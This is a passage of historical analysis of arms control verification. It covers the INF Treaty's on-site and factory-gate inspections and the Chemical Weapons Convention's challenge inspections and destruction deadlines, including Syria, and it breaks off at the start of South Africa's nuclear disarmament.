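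Negotiators had tried to stop this in 1970, and the old dispute returned at once. The United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of multiple warheads, with inspectors to check the missiles. The Soviet Union refused inspectors and proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests. Each proposal favored the side that made it. The Americans had already done much of their testing and the Soviets had not, so a test ban would have preserved the American lead. A production ban without inspectors would have required the United States to stop making a weapon it already had and trust that Soviet factories were not making one, since satellites and radar could observe test flights but not production inside factories.

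Production was hard to verify even for missiles with a single warhead. A country could make spare missiles and keep them in storage. These would matter less without launchers, but a crew might reload a silo after firing, or the government might break the agreement and bring out mobile launchers. On land, SALT I covered only fixed launchers, and the United States could only declare that it would consider Soviet mobile launchers inconsistent with the agreement's aims. An American official later explained that crews could move mobile launchers often and at night, and could hide them far more easily than silos. Verifying a 1987 ban on mobile missiles required inspectors on the ground.

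Negotiators could sometimes base a limit on something they could observe instead of something they could not. Under SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, if either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type would count as carrying them. This made it unnecessary to look inside each missile, but it meant counting some that might carry only one warhead.

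SALT I included one exchange that tested the order of moves. Above a certain number, for each new submarine missile launcher they added, the Soviets had to dismantle an older launcher on a schedule. In 1976 they admitted they were late in dismantling 41 old land-based launchers and agreed to finish before any more of the new submarines began sea trials. Both steps were visible from outside and either side could stop if the other fell behind, so neither had to trust the other much.

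Satellites came close to solving the sequencing dilemma for large weapons that were fixed or slow to build. But SALT I was a weak test of whether satellites could support deep disarmament, because it mostly froze forces and neither country had to give up a major advantage before checking the other. The limits also pushed competition towards what satellites could not see, just as the test ban had moved explosions underground. A government that could not add silos could still put more warheads on each missile.

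## On-site inspection in the INF Treaty of 1987

In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a nuclear missile that satellites could not reliably count. It carried three warheads, could reach any capital in western Europe, and travelled on a twelve-wheeled truck that also launched it. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history, counts 654 of them by 1987. From late 1983 the United States stationed its own mobile missiles in western Europe: the Pershing II ballistic missile, which a tractor could tow, and a small cruise missile that went four to a launcher.

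A satellite could photograph the garages at an SS-20 base but could not show how many held missiles or how many trucks were away. Production was also hard to monitor, because the Soviet Union was building a longer-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the SS-20, and had assembled both at the same plant. Verifying even a complete ban on the SS-20 would therefore require inspectors on the ground to watch the existing missiles being destroyed and to check that the plant made no more.

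President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed such a ban, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, on 8 December 1987. It covered all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The treaty gave each superpower's inspectors access to missile bases on the other's soil for the first time.

### Washington's demand and its retreat

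In November 1981, Reagan had offered not to deploy new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. In *No Losers*, Perkovich traces this offer to Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, and to the administration's need to look interested in arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons. The Soviet Union refused, and its negotiators walked out in November 1983 as the first Pershings arrived.

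The United States was just as demanding on verification. In this first round of talks, according to Coe and Vaynman, it asked for inspections "anytime anywhere", with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles. As long as Moscow refused, Washington had little reason to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories.

The Americans presented a draft treaty with detailed inspection rules on 4 March 1987, and by July the Soviets had accepted several of the main provisions in principle, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021). The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the gates of missile factories, while Moscow would let them inside. Documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that most of the 1987 proposals for more intrusive inspection came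 from the Soviets.

American officials now had to consider what Soviet visitors might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Some called the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspection. Major General William Burns, the head of the US disarmament agency, told Congress in 1988 that inspecting anywhere at any time "unnecessarily places at risk U.S. national security interests". In November 1987, the two governments had settled the missile limits but were still arguing over which American sites to exclude from inspection.

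Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of the Soviet offers were bluffs. But the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an arms control adviser in Moscow, show that officials were working on factory inspections before Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, so at least part of the change in the Soviet position was serious. Whether or not the offers were sincere, the United States had spent years demanding inspections that it could not accept itself.

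The United States could retreat partly because the proposed limit had changed. The Reykjavik formula would have let each side keep 100 warheads on these missiles outside Europe. An SS-20 in Siberia might then have been legal, and a factory could have kept making spares. Once the two sides agreed to ban the missiles everywhere, inspectors no longer had to keep an exact count of a permitted force.

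### Why Moscow let inspectors in

The Soviet Union first agreed to inspectors on its territory in negotiations about military exercises. Under the Stockholm Document of September 1986, which 35 states signed, a government could send four officers to inspect another country's large exercises, and the host could not refuse. Only five such inspections took place in 1987, but Soviet leaders had to overrule their own military to join the scheme.

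The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, argued over inspections that August. Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet negotiator, said that they would also give Moscow useful information about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. Hotta (2021) attributes the decision to cooperation between Gorbachev, Grinevsky and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience when he took the job.

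Shevardnadze later wrote that the old resistance to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Secrecy had hidden some of these from the Soviet leadership too, by protecting the arms industry from scrutiny at home. Inspectors would give Gorbachev a better view of the industry. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Soviet leaders now expected inspections to embarrass the generals but have little effect on the balance of power.

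This is convincing but incomplete. The weakness of a country's divisions is a real military secret, and Britain had refused inspectors between the wars to protect a very similar one. Gorbachev could treat revealing it as harmless partly because the Soviet Union now had about 40,000 nuclear warheads. Unlike in 1961, no inspector could learn enough to make attacking the country safe. Gorbachev probably also thought an attack less likely than his predecessors had.

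Gorbachev also had an economic reason to want an agreement. On 8 October 1986, according to a record that National Review reprinted from *Der Spiegel*, he told the Politburo that "the arms race is overloading our economy" and that they would not survive a second one. A state that expects to save more from a deal can tolerate more exposure to inspectors to get it. But the need to save money does not by itself explain why Soviet officials had stopped believing that inspectors were so dangerous.

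American strength explains the Soviet interest in the bargain better than it explains the change on inspection. Supporters of Reagan's policy could argue that Moscow gave in because of the Pershings. These missiles could strike targets in the Soviet Union within minutes, and without them the United States would have had much less to trade. In the same Politburo discussion, Gromyko called the SS-20 deployment "a major error". But Moscow first responded to the Pershings by leaving the talks, and it gave way on inspection almost three years later, under a new leader, in a negotiation that did not concern these missiles.

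Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal to abolish all nuclear weapons to the General Staff, which suggests that the generals were not simply obstructive. Some of those who drafted the proposal may have expected the West to refuse, but it made it harder for the military to oppose a much smaller agreement.

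### From the first lists to the last visits

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and arranged its obligations as follows:

1. On the first day, the two governments exchanged updated lists of their missiles and launchers, with photographs of each type, diagrams of the sites and their exact coordinates.
2. Baseline inspections of every listed site ran from 1 July to 29 August.
3. Each side had 18 months to eliminate its missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years to eliminate the rest, while the other's inspectors watched.
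4. When a side declared that a base had no more of these missiles, inspectors could make a close-out visit to confirm it.
5. Each side could also make short-notice visits to listed sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the annual quota as 20 for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 visits over 13 years.
6. Throughout the same 13 years, each side could keep inspectors at the gates of one factory, although this right could lapse early if the Soviet Union stopped assembling missiles that looked like the banned ones.

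The Soviet Union listed 1,846 missiles at 130 sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The United States listed 846 missiles at 31 sites. The first American team landed in Moscow on 1 July and, after a wait of at least four hours, named the SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. The Soviet side then had nine hours to take the team there. The inspectors could stay for 24 hours but finished in about eight. They could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold an item on the list, but they had no right to open anything smaller.

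The Soviets began destroying missiles on 22 July, while the baseline inspections were still going on. Inspection and disarmament were formally almost simultaneous, but in practice the sequence was closer to inspection first. If the treaty had collapsed that September, the Americans would have seen all 130 sites, and the Soviet Union would still have had most of its missiles.

Moscow could accept these inspections because much of what the inspectors saw would soon be gone. Detailed knowledge of an SS-20 base is of little use once the missiles have gone, and if the deal had failed early, crews could have driven the missiles elsewhere. The two governments were more careful about what would remain. Each could remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems before destroying a missile, so inspectors did not have to examine them.

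The SS-25 would survive as well, and the Americans worried that the Soviets might hide SS-20s at its bases. For the first three years, the Americans could ask up to six times a year for the Soviets to open the garage roofs and bring the missiles and launchers outside, but they had no general right to search the bases. The Soviets had six hours to comply, and the display could then last up to six hours, long enough for a satellite to take pictures.

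By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated all 2,692 missiles on their lists. The Soviet Union had given up more than twice as many as the United States and opened four times as many sites to inspection. It was the leading power in this class of weapon, although it also had more to hide.

Unequal cuts were acceptable partly because both sides ended up with none of these missiles. Moscow also had more to gain from removing the American missiles, which could hit the Soviet Union from Europe, whereas the SS-20 could not reach most of the United States. It also kept thousands of warheads on longer-range missiles that could strike the SS-20's targets in Europe. Gorbachev told the Politburo that he could no longer treat security "from a purely arithmetical standpoint".

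Some Russians never accepted this reasoning. Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, lists the unequal cuts among the treaty's controversial features. Russian critics particularly resented the loss of the Oka, or SS-23, one of the most advanced Soviet missiles. The Soviet military put its range at about 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit.

The Oka also exposed a gap in the inspections. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have several dozen of these missiles. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty, but it had not told the Americans. Inspectors had not found the missiles because they could visit only listed sites. When American officials dropped their demand to search anywhere, they knew that Moscow would be able to hide some violations.

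The undeclared Okas made little military difference to the United States, which still had thousands of long-range warheads. The INF Treaty did not settle the old dispute over searching for hidden weapons, but it made it less urgent by abolishing only one class of missile and leaving the larger arsenals in place.

### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20, and were still assembling the SS-25, at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Up to 30 Americans could live there and watch the plant's gates day and night. They could patrol the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and measure departing vehicles, but they could not enter the plant.

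Each SS-25 left by rail in a sealed canister that could also have held an SS-20. Opening every canister would have shown which missile was inside, but it would also have revealed far too much to the Americans about the SS-25, which the Soviet Union was entitled to build. The treaty let American inspectors open eight canisters of their choice each year.

Opening eight canisters a year would deter large-scale cheating better than small-scale cheating. Suppose the plant ships 60 canisters a year and ten contain banned missiles. Inspectors choosing at random would have about a 79 per cent chance of opening at least one of the ten. If only three contained banned missiles, the chance would fall to about 35 per cent.

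To check the rest, the Americans used an X-ray machine called CargoScan. A cable pulled the railcar through the machine, which measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage inside the closed canister. Harahan gives the second stage's length as 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25. Inspectors could therefore tell that a missile was not an SS-20 without learning much else about it.

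In late 1983, just after the first talks broke down, the Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates. Sandia later built a full-scale test site. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* argues that this early work mattered because the methods were available when the politics changed. The work could not have produced a treaty by itself, but without it negotiators might have had to choose between opening the canisters and trusting the labels.

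Even so, CargoScan was not ready for use until early 1990, although the inspectors had arrived in July 1988. Soviet officials then objected to how the Americans would store its data and to the safety rules for the X-rays. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. It stayed in the inspection area until 9 March, when the Soviets moved it out over American protests, and two more missiles left the same day without a scan. Lifflander (2015) recalls the affair as the "Votkinsk missile crisis".

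Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The experts agreed on changes to the procedures after five days, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month. The Soviets later complained that its images showed several centimetres more of the missile than the rules allowed. The machine was meant to protect Soviet secrets, but the Soviets still had to trust that a foreign device recorded no more than its makers claimed.

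Soviet inspectors went to a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The plant had stopped making them in June 1987, so the Soviets had little reason to expect a banned motor to come out, but they inspected it because American inspectors were at Votkinsk. In a typical week 400 to 500 vehicles used the plant, and the inspectors measured the cargo of those big enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II. The surrounding complex also made motors for the newest American long-range missiles, so the United States accepted some risk of espionage in return for access to Votkinsk.

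Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that nobody had complained that the inspections compromised anyone's security. He was not a neutral judge, since he had supported them from the start, but both governments later accepted inspectors in START I, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range weapons.

### The end of the treaties

After the Soviet Union broke up, the INF inspections continued in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan until they ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, and later identified it as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile could not fly more than 500 kilometres.

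An article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia show the missile to American experts, who could estimate its range from the size of its fuel tanks. The two sides could agree on how to cover features unrelated to range. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's canister. American officials stayed away, arguing that a stationary exhibit could not prove the missile's range, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August.

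The old inspections would probably not have prevented the violation. A different company, based in Yekaterinburg, developed the 9M729, so inspectors at the gates of Votkinsk would not have seen it. The short-notice visits covered only the sites on the original lists. American intelligence found the missile anyway, but finding it did not make Russia give it up. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. If so, better inspection might have exposed the missile sooner but would not have removed Russia's motive for building it.

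Between 2019 and 2021, Russia proposed that neither side deploy INF-range missiles in Europe. VCDNP's *Assessing the Prospects for Russia's INF 2.0 Proposal* reports that the offer came to include the 9M729 missile and a promise to work out verification. Private discussions in January 2022 showed some potential, but Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. On 4 August 2025, Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by its moratorium on deploying these missiles. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, from doc.surf, lists that day as the date of Russia's withdrawal.

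New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, inherited much of the INF system, including data exchanges and visits to bases. The United States and Russia stopped the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes it as the last binding arrangement for openness about American and Russian strategic forces.

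The INF system worked well for a known stock of weapons that both governments had decided to destroy within three years. It was less suited to catching a new missile from a new factory decades later, and it gave neither side a way to keep inspectors in a country that no longer wanted them. When New START expired, the two countries' inspectors had not visited each other's missile bases for almost six years. Negotiators of any successor treaty would need new declarations and new baseline inspections, and would again have to decide how much of that to complete before either side gave anything up.

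## Inspection and destruction deadlines in the Chemical Weapons Convention

While the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty, which required them to scrap one class of missile, about 40 countries in Geneva were discussing a treaty to abolish chemical weapons everywhere. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but states could still make and store it. Iraq used it repeatedly against Iran in the 1980s.

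The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Its members set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, to carry out inspections.

Satellites could do little to verify a ban on chemical weapons, because a factory that makes nerve agent can look like one that makes pesticide. Negotiators therefore had to decide how freely inspectors could enter suspected sites. They also expected destruction to take about ten years, so they had to decide which countries would still have chemical weapons in the meantime.

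### The right to inspect any site

Throughout the 1970s, Western governments insisted on international inspections, while the Soviet Union and its allies wanted each state to rely mainly on its own means of checking. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, traces how the gap narrowed. In 1982 the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors regularly watch the destruction of stocks, but it did not offer mandatory inspections of suspected sites.

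In April 1984 US Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty that went much further. Any member could request a short-notice challenge inspection of another member's military bases and other government sites. If a panel of five countries, always including the United States and the Soviet Union, approved the request, the host would have to accept. Delegations from every political bloc disliked the panel because it let a few governments control a right that all members were supposed to have.

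The host could still refuse inspections at private sites, because the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. This favoured the United States, since many American chemical plants would have been exempt, while inspectors could have entered any Soviet factory because the state owned them all. In 1986 the United States extended the duty to accept inspections to private sites that supplied a government. The Soviet Union wanted to include every private site, even the foreign plants of American companies.

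The two sides also disagreed about when a state should reveal where it kept its chemical weapons. Western governments wanted the locations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect. The Soviet bloc wanted to keep each location secret until just before the weapons there were destroyed, which could have been years later. In January 1986 Gorbachev agreed to declare Soviet stocks within 30 days. In the second half of 1987 the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections at all sites with no right of refusal, as part of the same policy change that opened its missile bases to Americans. By then France was the only country that officially opposed early disclosure.

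### British trials and American doubts

Britain suggested in 1986 that a host country should be able to offer alternatives to full access, such as samples taken nearby, at very sensitive sites. It then tested whether inspectors could get convincing answers without learning military secrets. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, the defence ministry carried out six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years.

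*Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes what the British learned from trial inspections. In the early trials, inspectors had to argue for access "inch by inch". When they got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious, because they could not see why anyone had kept them out. The hosts then tried letting the inspectors choose which areas to see. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, inspectors could enter any 20 per cent of the bunkers, after staff had covered the sensitive parts of the weapons. At a nuclear weapons plant, the hosts divided one especially secret building into about 40 zones and again let the inspectors pick up to 20 per cent. The team included a nuclear scientist but could not work out what the building was for.

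Cooper's view that the inspectors' free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of the zones is too strong. If a state hid chemical shells in one of 40 zones and inspectors picked eight at random, they would miss the shells four times out of five. If the shells were in three zones, the inspectors would have about a 50 per cent chance of finding some. The method protects secrets very well, but it leaves inspectors far from certain that no small stock is hidden.

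The trials did persuade the British government. In 1990, a British minister told the Geneva conference that Britain could grant access to any site in the country. Molander (1990), a Swedish negotiator, reports in *The Chemical Weapons Negotiations at a Critical Juncture* that Western delegates took this as a message for Washington, which was reviewing its policy and seemed to be moving towards a right to refuse access. Molander wrote that the United States was coming round to "not taking yes for an answer". American officials had made the same retreat in the INF talks.

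China objected more openly. It wanted to limit challenge inspections to sites "relevant" to the treaty and to have a political body, presumably the treaty's Executive Council, approve each one. Molander pointed out that the council would have no independent information about whether a site was relevant, so its members would probably side with whichever country they liked better. Meanwhile, the suspected state could remove any evidence. No other country supported the Chinese proposal in substance. Many non-aligned countries had been wary of challenge inspections, but those taking part in the talks were now willing to accept them if the international organisation, rather than the accusing state, ran them.

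### Who would keep the last weapons

France worried that if every country destroyed its chemical weapons at the same rate over the planned ten years, a country with a small stock would soon have too little to matter in a war, while the United States and the Soviet Union would still have thousands of tonnes. In 1987 it proposed that every member be allowed a "security stock" of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes of chemical agent until the last two years of that period. A member without such a stock could produce one at a single plant under international inspection and store it at five undeclared locations.

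France's proposal would have protected the lagging powers, but it would also have let countries without chemical weapons start making them under a treaty meant to abolish such weapons. Almost every other delegation objected, and France withdrew the proposal.

West Germany and Italy proposed that the countries with the largest stocks reduce them to an agreed level in the first five years, before other countries began reducing theirs. The superpowers preferred to let stocks level out by the eighth year.

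The United States also wanted to keep a reserve. In September 1989 Bush, by then president, offered to destroy 98 per cent of the American stock within eight years of the treaty taking effect, if the Soviet Union joined, and the last 2 per cent only when every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Bernauer estimates the remainder at 500 to 800 tonnes, not far below a French security stock. Bush also proposed that the two superpowers destroy more than 80 per cent of their stocks before there was a treaty. This was less generous than it sounded, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the older American weapons, and the Soviet Union had no plant to destroy its own.

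Washington argued that other countries would have less reason to join if the superpowers had already given up all their chemical weapons. This was a reasonable argument, since a government with a hostile neighbour outside the treaty might want another country to retain the means to retaliate. But nobody could say exactly which countries were "capable", and any one of them could have kept the American stock in existence by staying out of the treaty.

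In June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and begin destroying their stocks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*, destruction would start by the end of 1992 and reduce each side's stock to 5,000 tonnes by 2002. The agreement never took effect. The two governments also proposed that members of the future Chemical Weapons Convention meet in its eighth year to decide whether to destroy the last stocks. Any state that had formally declared chemical weapons by the end of 1991 could veto the decision, and at the time only the two superpowers had done so.

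Molander describes an "indignant outcry" from non-aligned countries and "sullen, silent despair" among most American allies. Small states would have had to open their territory and renounce chemical weapons for good, while the two leading powers reserved the right to keep theirs. Molander also thought the plan would encourage the spread of chemical weapons by exaggerating their importance.

The Trench (2018), a website on chemical and biological weapons, credits the Gulf War of early 1991 with pushing the negotiations to a conclusion. Iraq's arsenal had made the danger obvious, and the American-led coalition had defeated Iraq without using chemical weapons, which made it harder to claim that the United States needed them. On 13 May 1991, Bush's *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991) committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying its whole stock within ten years of the treaty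 taking effect. It also gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty was in force.

Bush still wanted to put pressure on countries that stayed out, but he now proposed that members do this by refusing to sell them materials related to chemical weapons. This was a better incentive than the 2 per cent because it would penalize outsiders without requiring any member to stay armed.

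### What the deadlines meant for large and small stocks

The final treaty puts declarations and inspections before most of the destruction. A state must declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of joining. FAS's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV* reproduces the detailed rules, which require the state to list the quantity of each chemical, give the coordinates of every depot and provide a diagram showing the bunkers. Inspectors then promptly check the list. From that point, the state may remove the weapons from the depot only to destroy them.

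Countries must begin destroying their most dangerous chemical weapons within two years. The treaty required its original members to destroy at least 1 per cent of these weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten. The table applies this schedule to one country with 30,000 tonnes, roughly the size of the American stock, and another with 1,000 tonnes.

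| Years after the treaty took effect | Minimum cut | Large stock left (tonnes) | Small stock left (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1% | 29,700 | 990 |
| 5 | 20% | 24,000 | 800 |
| 7 | 45% | 16,500 | 550 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The rules refer to a "principle of levelling out", but countries destroy equal percentages of their stocks, so the stocks become equal only at zero. Until then the large country can keep 30 times as much as the small one. If the treaty collapsed after seven years, the large country could have 16,500 tonnes and the small one 550, which is below the minimum France had thought militarily useful. The small country would also have shown inspectors all its depots in the first months. Unlike the mobile missiles under the INF Treaty, its weapons would have had to stay where the other members knew they were. A country that never had chemical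 weapons is even more exposed, because it cannot retaliate in kind.

The large country risks much less, because it still has more than half its stock if the small one quits in the seventh year. In effect, the treaty gave the leading powers inspection first, and the slow start to destruction gave them plenty of time to see whether inspection worked.

The West German and Italian plan would have been fairer to small states. But a large country with 30,000 tonnes would have had to destroy more than 7,000 tonnes a year to get down to 1,000 between the first and fifth years. The United States and Russia both proved unable to destroy their weapons nearly that fast, so the plan would probably have failed even if they had accepted it.

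### A challenge inspection hour by hour

Routine inspections cover what states declare. For anything else, a member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The requesting member has to describe its concern and give the information behind it. The Executive Council can stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, but it has only 12 hours to do so, according to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* from IDSA, an Indian defence institute.

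Stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of all 41 council members, or 31 votes. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote to stop it, whether they support it, abstain or stay away. China had wanted a vote to start each inspection, which would have made it much easier for a suspected state's friends to block one.

The treaty's timetable, given in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, runs as follows:

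1. At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the OPCW tells the host which site they want to see.
2. At hour 0 the team arrives at the point of entry. The accusing state may send an observer, but none of its citizens can be on the team.
3. By hour 12 the host has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
4. By hour 24 it has to accept the boundary in the request or propose a different one, which must enclose the whole of the area requested.
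5. By hour 36 it has to bring the team to the boundary. The inspectors can then watch the exits, check departing vehicles other than personal cars, and take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site.
6. If they still disagree about the boundary, they can negotiate there for up to 72 hours, after which the host's version stands.
7. By hour 108 the host has to let the team inside the area originally requested. The team then has up to 84 hours for the inspection, unless the host agrees to more.

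Inside the site, under managed access, the host can, for example, remove papers, limit chemical tests to checking for listed substances, or let inspectors pick only a percentage of the buildings to enter, as the British had done. In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation.

Negotiators had argued over whether the accusing state, the inspectors or the council should make the final decision on access. The treaty leaves much of that decision with the host, which can also cite its constitutional limits on searches. But the inspectors have to report how far the host cooperated, so other governments can draw conclusions if it refuses access.

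The host can have 120 hours between learning the location and opening the site. Asada (2006), in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, cites experts who thought this delay tolerable because traces of nerve agent remain in production equipment even after thorough cleaning. That argument is good for factories but weaker for depots, where a host could have up to 48 hours to truck away sealed shells before any inspector reached the gate. Until then, only the host would be recording the traffic, and a cheating host would be unlikely to record those trucks. The inspectors might therefore miss them, although satellites or spies might not.

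### Why nobody has requested one

Some negotiators expected three or four challenge inspections a year. Mathews (2006), in *The First Review Conference of the CWC*, found that no member had requested one in the treaty's first eight years, and there is no public record of one since.

Members have settled some doubts by asking each other for explanations, which the treaty also allows. A state that has to accept a challenge inspection can retaliate by demanding one of its accuser. Bernauer reports that many observers saw this risk as the strongest protection against abusive requests. It probably discourages justified ones too. The accuser also risks that the inspectors will find nothing, since the suspected state could then claim that the OPCW had cleared it.

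Even Britain, which had done much to make challenge inspections workable, did not request one in March 2018, when it accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent. Instead, it asked the OPCW to analyse samples from Salisbury. An inspection in Russia would have had little chance of success, because the attackers needed only a tiny amount of the agent, which almost any laboratory could have held.

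The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some governments from building a secret factory, so the lack of requests does not prove that the system failed. But after almost three decades without such an inspection, a government may reasonably doubt that it will be the first to face one.

### The missed deadlines

Destroying the declared weapons took 26 years instead of ten. The treaty allowed extensions only up to 15 years, until April 2012. The United States and Russia, which had declared by far the largest stocks, both missed that date. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the delays to environmental concerns and complications in the process. In December 2011 the members voted to let destruction continue past that date under closer reporting, with only Iran voting against.

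The superpowers had spent years negotiating a balanced order of destruction, but they did not keep to it. Russia did not finish destroying the first 1 per cent of its stock until 2003, three years late, when the United States had already destroyed more than a fifth of its own. A strict action-for-action rule would have required the United States to stop, but it carried on and helped to pay for a Russian destruction plant.

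Mathews explains that by then governments cared much less about the balance of chemical stocks. The American and Russian presidents had declared in 2001 that neither country regarded the other as an enemy, and member states worried more about terrorists stealing the weapons. Both countries also had nuclear weapons, so neither needed chemical weapons to deter the other. The delays are therefore weak evidence that two hostile states would tolerate the same imbalance.

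Russia announced in September 2017 that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023 in Kentucky. The OPCW then confirmed that all eight countries that had declared chemical weapons had destroyed them, about 72,000 tonnes in total. The Salisbury poisoning came less than six months after Russia's announcement, so the declared total may not have included every weapon that existed.

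### Syria's nine months

Syria, one of the eight, had to follow a much faster timetable. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syrian government forces in response. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention.

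Syria had a week to list its weapons instead of the usual 30 days. It had until 1 November 2013 to destroy its production equipment and until the middle of 2014 to eliminate the rest of its chemical weapons programme. Inspectors could also visit undeclared sites identified by another member state, unless the OPCW's Director-General considered the visit unwarranted. This was close to a challenge inspection but did not require the usual formal request.

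By late October 2013, inspectors had visited 21 of Syria's 23 declared sites. The other two were too dangerous to reach because of the civil war. Syria met the deadline for production equipment but missed several for the chemicals. The last of about 1,300 declared tonnes left the country on 23 June 2014. The most dangerous chemicals were destroyed at sea on an American ship, and the rest at plants in several countries.

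This speed was possible partly because Syria stored most of its chemicals in bulk containers, not in loaded shells, and could ship them abroad. Syria also had an unusually strong reason to comply, because it feared American bombing and because Russia, its main ally, had helped design the plan.

The haste left little time to check whether the first list was complete. Syria later amended its declaration many times, and OPCW experts continued to find gaps in it. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, but Syria and Russia denied that it was responsible. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

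American diplomats warned in 1961 that inspectors who only watched declared weapons being destroyed would miss the hidden ones, and this seems to have happened in Syria. But insisting on a complete, checked list before anything left the country might have been worse, because 1,300 tonnes of chemicals would have stayed in a civil war, available to the government and perhaps to the armed groups fighting it.

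Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities invited the inspectors back, and in 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might still contain remnants of the old chemical weapons programme.

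## South Africa and Iraq, which disarmed before they were inspected

In Syria, inspectors visited most of the declared sites before the chemicals left the country, but South Africa and Iraq each destroyed weapons that no inspector had seen and then had to show that the weapons were gone. South Africa largely succeeded, but Iraq failed, and in 2003 the United States invaded, citing weapons that Iraq had mostly destroyed twelve years earlier.

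### South Africa's secret disarmament

Between 1979 and 1989 South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and decided within two months to give them up. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of South Africa's nuclear decisions, attributes the decision mainly to the approaching end of apartheid. The white government did not want to leave the bombs to the African National Congress (ANC), which later won the first democratic election. The government also had less to fear abroad, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending.

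The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), a report by the agency that inspects nuclear material around the world, gives the order of events:

1. In February 1990 South Africa shut the plant that enriched uranium for the bombs, and de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle them.
2. On 10 July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons unless they are one of the five recognised nuclear powers.
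3. By 6 September 1991 workers had melted down the last of the bombs' uranium and returned it to the civilian atomic energy corporation.
4. On 16 September South Africa signed an inspection agreement. It declared its nuclear material on 30 October, and inspectors arrived in November.
5. Between 17 and 23 March 1993 officials destroyed most of the programme's secret documents.
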